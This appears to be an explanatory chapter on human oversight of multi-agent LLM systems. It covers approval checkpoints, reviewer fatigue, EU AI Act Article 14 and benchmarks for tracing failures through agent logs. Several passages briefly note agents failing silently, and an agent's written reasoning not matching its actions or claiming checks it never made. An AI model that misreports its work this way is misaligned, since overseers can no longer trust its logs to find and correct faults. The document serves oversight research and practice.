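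Some faults have no such effect at first. Sun and colleagues made 500 changes to programs that altered their documented behaviour while the existing tests still passed. A billing program could round refunds wrongly and work perfectly until the first refund. Top-level review won't reveal this, so the firm has to rely on proofs, better tests or a reviewer who knows that refunds matter. If none of these is available, the manager can keep the old database longer so that the firm can still correct a fault it discovers later.

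### Keeping reviews from becoming routine

People refuse fewer dangerous requests as the number of approvals grows, and they can start approving requests at a checkpoint without really reviewing them. The study by Hossain and colleagues may understate this problem, because half of its requests were unsafe, a far larger share than a manager would normally see.

The five review points reduce the number of requests, but the firm also has to measure whether reviewers still read them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends giving reviewers packets of effects and evidence, and measuring the reviewers' workload and the errors that remain. To check whether reviewers are reading the requests, the firm could occasionally insert one that they should refuse, and use software to block the action even if they approve it.

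Suppose reviewers refuse only 6 of 20 such requests for a switch-over. The chance of catching a fault is 30% rather than 60%, which halves the value of the review from €300 to €150 a minute. The manager could remove minor approvals, ask a second person to review the request or schedule the decision for the morning. If none of these raises the refusal rate, the checkpoint provides much less protection than someone reading the firm's procedures would expect.

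Good results can also justify fewer reviews. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability. If many checks of ordinary table copies find no errors, the firm could sample fewer of them. It should return to the earlier rate when it changes the model or the instructions, since the past results may no longer apply.

### What Article 14 will require

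Article 14 of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems to match each system's risks, autonomy and context. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, monitor it, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 14 sets no general limit on how many decisions one person may oversee.

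As of December 2026, these requirements don't apply yet. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to the Council of the European Union's *Timeline*. An ordinary database move would probably not count as high-risk.

The requirement for a safe stop is still useful for the billing move, because if the manager halts the switch-over halfway, some new invoices may be in one database and some in the other. The orchestrator should therefore plan how to return to the old database before it asks for approval to start.

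## Tracing a failure through the task graph

Returning to the old database restores the service, but the fault may reappear at the next attempt unless the firm finds out where it began. Suppose a customer complains after the switch-over about an invoice for €4,990 instead of €49.90. The agent that carried out the switch-over followed its contract. The exporter supplied amounts in cents and the importer read them as euros, because the agent one level up had written their two contracts without specifying a unit.

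An agent can fail silently, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out, whereas a traditional program often stops with an error message at the point of failure. Other agents then build on the failed agent's result. In a trip-planning example from *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), an agent recorded nightly accommodation prices as if they covered both nights. A later check corrected the food and activities budget but left the accommodation total unchanged. Zhang, Feng and colleagues collected 1,140 failed runs, in which a median of 48 recorded steps came after the original error.

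### What to record for each task

To trace the wrong invoice back to the two contracts, the firm needs seven records for each task:

| Record | What it reveals about the wrong invoice |
|---|---|
| The contract as issued | Neither contract specified a unit |
| Identifiers of the task, its parent and its children | The same agent wrote both contracts |
| Inputs and their sources | The importer's file came from the exporter |
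| Actions, including tool calls and their outputs | The importer stored 4990 without dividing it by 100 |
| The result | The exporter's file contained 4990 and no unit label |
| Checks, with who made them and on what data | An agent tested the importer on a sample file in euros |
| Later changes to the contract | Nobody added a unit after the work began |

Many logs record what agents produced but not what they received. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 184 such logs and judged that developers couldn't reliably find the cause of failure in at least 21% of them. They then collected 220 failures with complete records, including each agent's instructions, full input, output and tool calls. An AI system correctly identified the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases when given these records, but in only 19% when the inputs were removed.

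Their records have no separate entries for checks or contract changes. A task graph needs both kinds of entry, because a result may have passed a check against an earlier version of its contract. The inputs in the billing move also contain customer data, so the firm may prefer to keep them in a protected store and log only a link and a checksum.

### Naming the agent and the step

Failure attribution means finding the agent and the step responsible for a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for automating this. The benchmark contains 184 failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the logs, or about 27 minutes per log, and were unsure about 15 to 30% of their labels.

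The benchmark defines the origin of a failure by asking what would have prevented it. Let τ be the failed run and τ′ the same run with one action corrected and the later actions adjusted to fit. Z is 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. The action is a decisive error if:

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If several actions meet this condition, the earliest counts as the origin.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find which agent caused a failure and at which step. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly chose the half that seemed to contain the error. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Going step by step was best for naming the step, but was only 14.2% accurate, compared with about 12% for random guesses. On the longest logs, with 93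 to 130 steps, all three methods had an accuracy close to zero.

### Working back from the failure

These methods treat a log as one long text. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*, instead reconstruct the structure of the work before looking for the error. Their method, CHIEF, dates from February 2026 and uses a language model throughout:

1. **Divide the log into sub-tasks.** The model drafts a division, using similar solved tasks as examples, and corrects it against the log. For each agent in a sub-task, it extracts what the agent observed, thought, did and obtained.
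2. **Link causes to effects.** It connects sub-tasks, agents and individual steps, and records which earlier output each step used.
3. **State what should have happened.** For each sub-task, it writes down the goal, the preconditions, the evidence to check and the criteria for success.
4. **Work backwards.** Starting from the last sub-task, it marks those that missed their criteria, then the agents within them and finally the steps.
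5. **Separate origins from consequences.** If a marked step had correct inputs but produced a wrong output, the error began there. Otherwise, the model follows the links further back. It dismisses errors that an agent later corrected.

The fifth step also deals with loops. If an orchestrator keeps issuing the same instruction despite repeated errors, CHIEF attributes the failure to the orchestrator. If the orchestrator tries new approaches and the sub-agent still fails, CHIEF attributes the failure to the sub-agent.

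Wang and colleagues compared CHIEF with other methods on Who&When, including one that reruns the failed task many times and looks for statistical patterns. In these tests, the methods also received the correct answer to the original task:

| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Tokens per long log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the whole log at once | 50.0% | 5.2% | 61.1% | 13.5% | 21,581 |
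| Repeated reruns | 62.1% | 41.4% | 55.6% | 23.8% | 431,620 |
| CHIEF | 77.6% | 29.3% | 76.8% | 52.0% | 55,085 |

The graph is not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues gave the model the graph without the later steps of the method, its accuracy at naming the agent at fault on long logs fell to 37.9%, lower than when it read the plain log.

If the firm in the billing move had recorded the identifiers and sources, it wouldn't need a model to guess the sub-tasks and links. It could also take the success criteria from the contracts, but checking each agent against its own criteria wouldn't show where the wrong invoice originated, because the exporter and importer both met theirs. Whoever traces the failure also has to compare the two contracts with each other and with their parent's contract.

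### Newer models and harder logs

Without a special method, current models do much better than GPT-4o. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on Who&When with ordinary prompts. Claude Opus 5 named the right step in 51% of short logs and 36% of long ones. The percentages suggest that the test used only about 28 long logs, so one log changes the 36% figure by almost four points.

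The runs in LongRCA Bench are much longer, at 156 steps on average. The best of six methods retrieves suspicious steps together with the instructions that preceded them, then judges whether an agent introduced the error or faithfully carried out a faulty instruction. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and named the responsible role in 51.1%, compared with 40.3% for always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task. On a sample of 200 runs, using GPT-5.6 Sol raised the method's accuracy at finding the exact step from 27% to 30%.

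Some published scores are much higher because researchers planted the errors. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small program that found the exact faulty step in 90.9% of runs with planted errors but only 27.1% of runs that had failed naturally. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) explains how planted errors can inflate scores. In two of the agent systems that *RecordRoute* used, a simple classifier found 95 to 100% of the faulty steps by reading the agent's reasoning at each step without comparing it with the rest of the run, so it must have recognised the wording of planted errors.

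That wouldn't help with the wrong invoice, because 4990 looks normal until someone compares the two databases. The firm should therefore test a tracing tool on its own past failures. It should also be careful when it plants faults to test reviewers, who may learn to recognise the planted ones without getting better at finding real ones.

### Specification, coordination and verification

Before researchers tried to locate individual errors, they sorted failures by type. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied the logs of seven popular systems and divided the failures into three groups:

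| Group | Share | Example of a failure in the group |
|---|---|---|
| System design, including specification | 44.2% | An agent disobeys the task specification (11.8%) |
| Coordination between agents | 32.3% | An agent doesn't ask about something unclear (6.8%) |
| Verification | 23.5% | An agent checks a result incorrectly (9.1%) |

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists each type's share. The figures come from systems and models from 2025 or earlier, so they are a poor guide to how often each type occurs today.

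Later researchers still use the groups but have found that failures don't always fit into one of them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) matches two observed failures to types in the taxonomy, while a third fits none cleanly. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for each failure because causes often interact. The wrong invoice would need a label from every group because the contracts lacked a unit, the agent that wrote the importer didn't ask for one, and the final check didn't compare what customers owed.

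*TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports that in 486 failed runs of customer-service and programming tasks, about 60% of the critical errors occurred while the agent was reasoning, mainly because it misinterpreted information it had already gathered. This differs from the earlier shares but doesn't refute them, since the tasks were different and the categories refer to stages of an agent's work. It does suggest that a better specification won't prevent every failure, because an agent can misread a clear contract.

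### When a failure has several causes

The invoice would have been right if the contracts had specified a unit, the agent that wrote the importer had asked, or the final check had been better. Who&When attributes a failure to the earliest decisive error, which here would be the missing unit in the contracts. Chen and colleagues instead blame a later agent if it was responsible for catching the error and missed it, because until then the system could still have recovered. Under their rule, the origin could be the final check.

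Experts disagree in practice too. For LongRCA Bench, two people who labelled the same run chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found disagreement in up to about 60% of cases and argues that several answers can be valid. It keeps every step that an expert marked and ranks the steps by how many experts marked them. Such a list is more useful to the firm than a single step, because the firm can use it to correct both the contracts and the final check. A single answer may still be needed to decide who bears a loss, but that decision depends on the liability terms as well as the log.

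CHIEF looks for one decisive error. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested it on failures that build up from many small deviations, such as three interruptions that together exceed the downtime limit.

### Long logs and unreliable explanations

The logs that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines. At one second per line, a person would need over four hours to read one log. Tools can shorten the search by suggesting a few candidate steps. On one set of natural failures, the top three suggestions from RecordRoute included the labelled step 78% of the time. But those runs had only about nine steps each, so three random guesses would have included it 35% of the time.

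An agent's explanation of its own work can also mislead whoever reads the log. Cemri and colleagues list a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action as one type of failure. AI judges rely heavily on the reasoning that agents write in logs. When Xu and Gao removed it from logs with planted errors, the accuracy of three judges fell by 42 to 46 percentage points. If the agent that wrote the importer claims to have confirmed the unit, the firm should check the log for a tool call that opened the old database's documentation.

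Even a perfect trace comes too late to prevent some harm. By the time the firm finds the missing unit, customers may have paid the wrong amounts. If an agent has already deleted the old database, the firm has also lost the evidence that 4990 meant cents. Zhang, Feng and colleagues point out that detecting an error during a run, which their benchmark doesn't test, is a separate problem because a monitor has only the steps so far and may raise false alarms.

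### From traced failures to better contracts and checkpoints

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a wrong attribution can lead engineers to repair the wrong part. Attributions are more dependable when combined across many failures. On the long logs in Who&When, all three methods attributed the most failures to the same agent as the human experts did, even though the methods usually identified the wrong step. The firm should therefore wait for a pattern across failures before it reorganises its work, unless a person has confirmed the cause of a serious failure.

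The missing unit is easy to confirm from the two contracts. The firm can then require a unit in every contract that involves amounts, and have the final check also compare what customers owe. Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of one system they studied by 9.4% with a single change to its workflow.

The firm can also use traced failures to estimate the fault rates it needs to choose its checkpoints. Suppose it traces 20 failures in a year and finds that six began where one agent's output became another's input. If its projects contained 120 such handovers, at least 5% of them had a fault. If a fault causes an average loss of €50,000 and a five-minute comparison of the two contracts has a 60% chance of catching it, the comparison prevents an average loss of €300 per minute. This is as much as reviewing the switch-over prevents, so the firm should add a checkpoint at these handovers.

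The firm can test a new contract before relying on it by rerunning the export and import on a copy of the old data. Chen and colleagues used a similar method when they reran failed tasks from a suspected step to see whether a change there altered the outcome, which raised the accuracy of attribution from 30.3% to 33.3%. Agents may act differently each time, so one correct run is only weak evidence that the new contract works. If the old contracts produce wrong amounts in 40% of runs, ten correct runs in a row would be stronger evidence, because the old contracts would achieve that only about 0.6% of the time.
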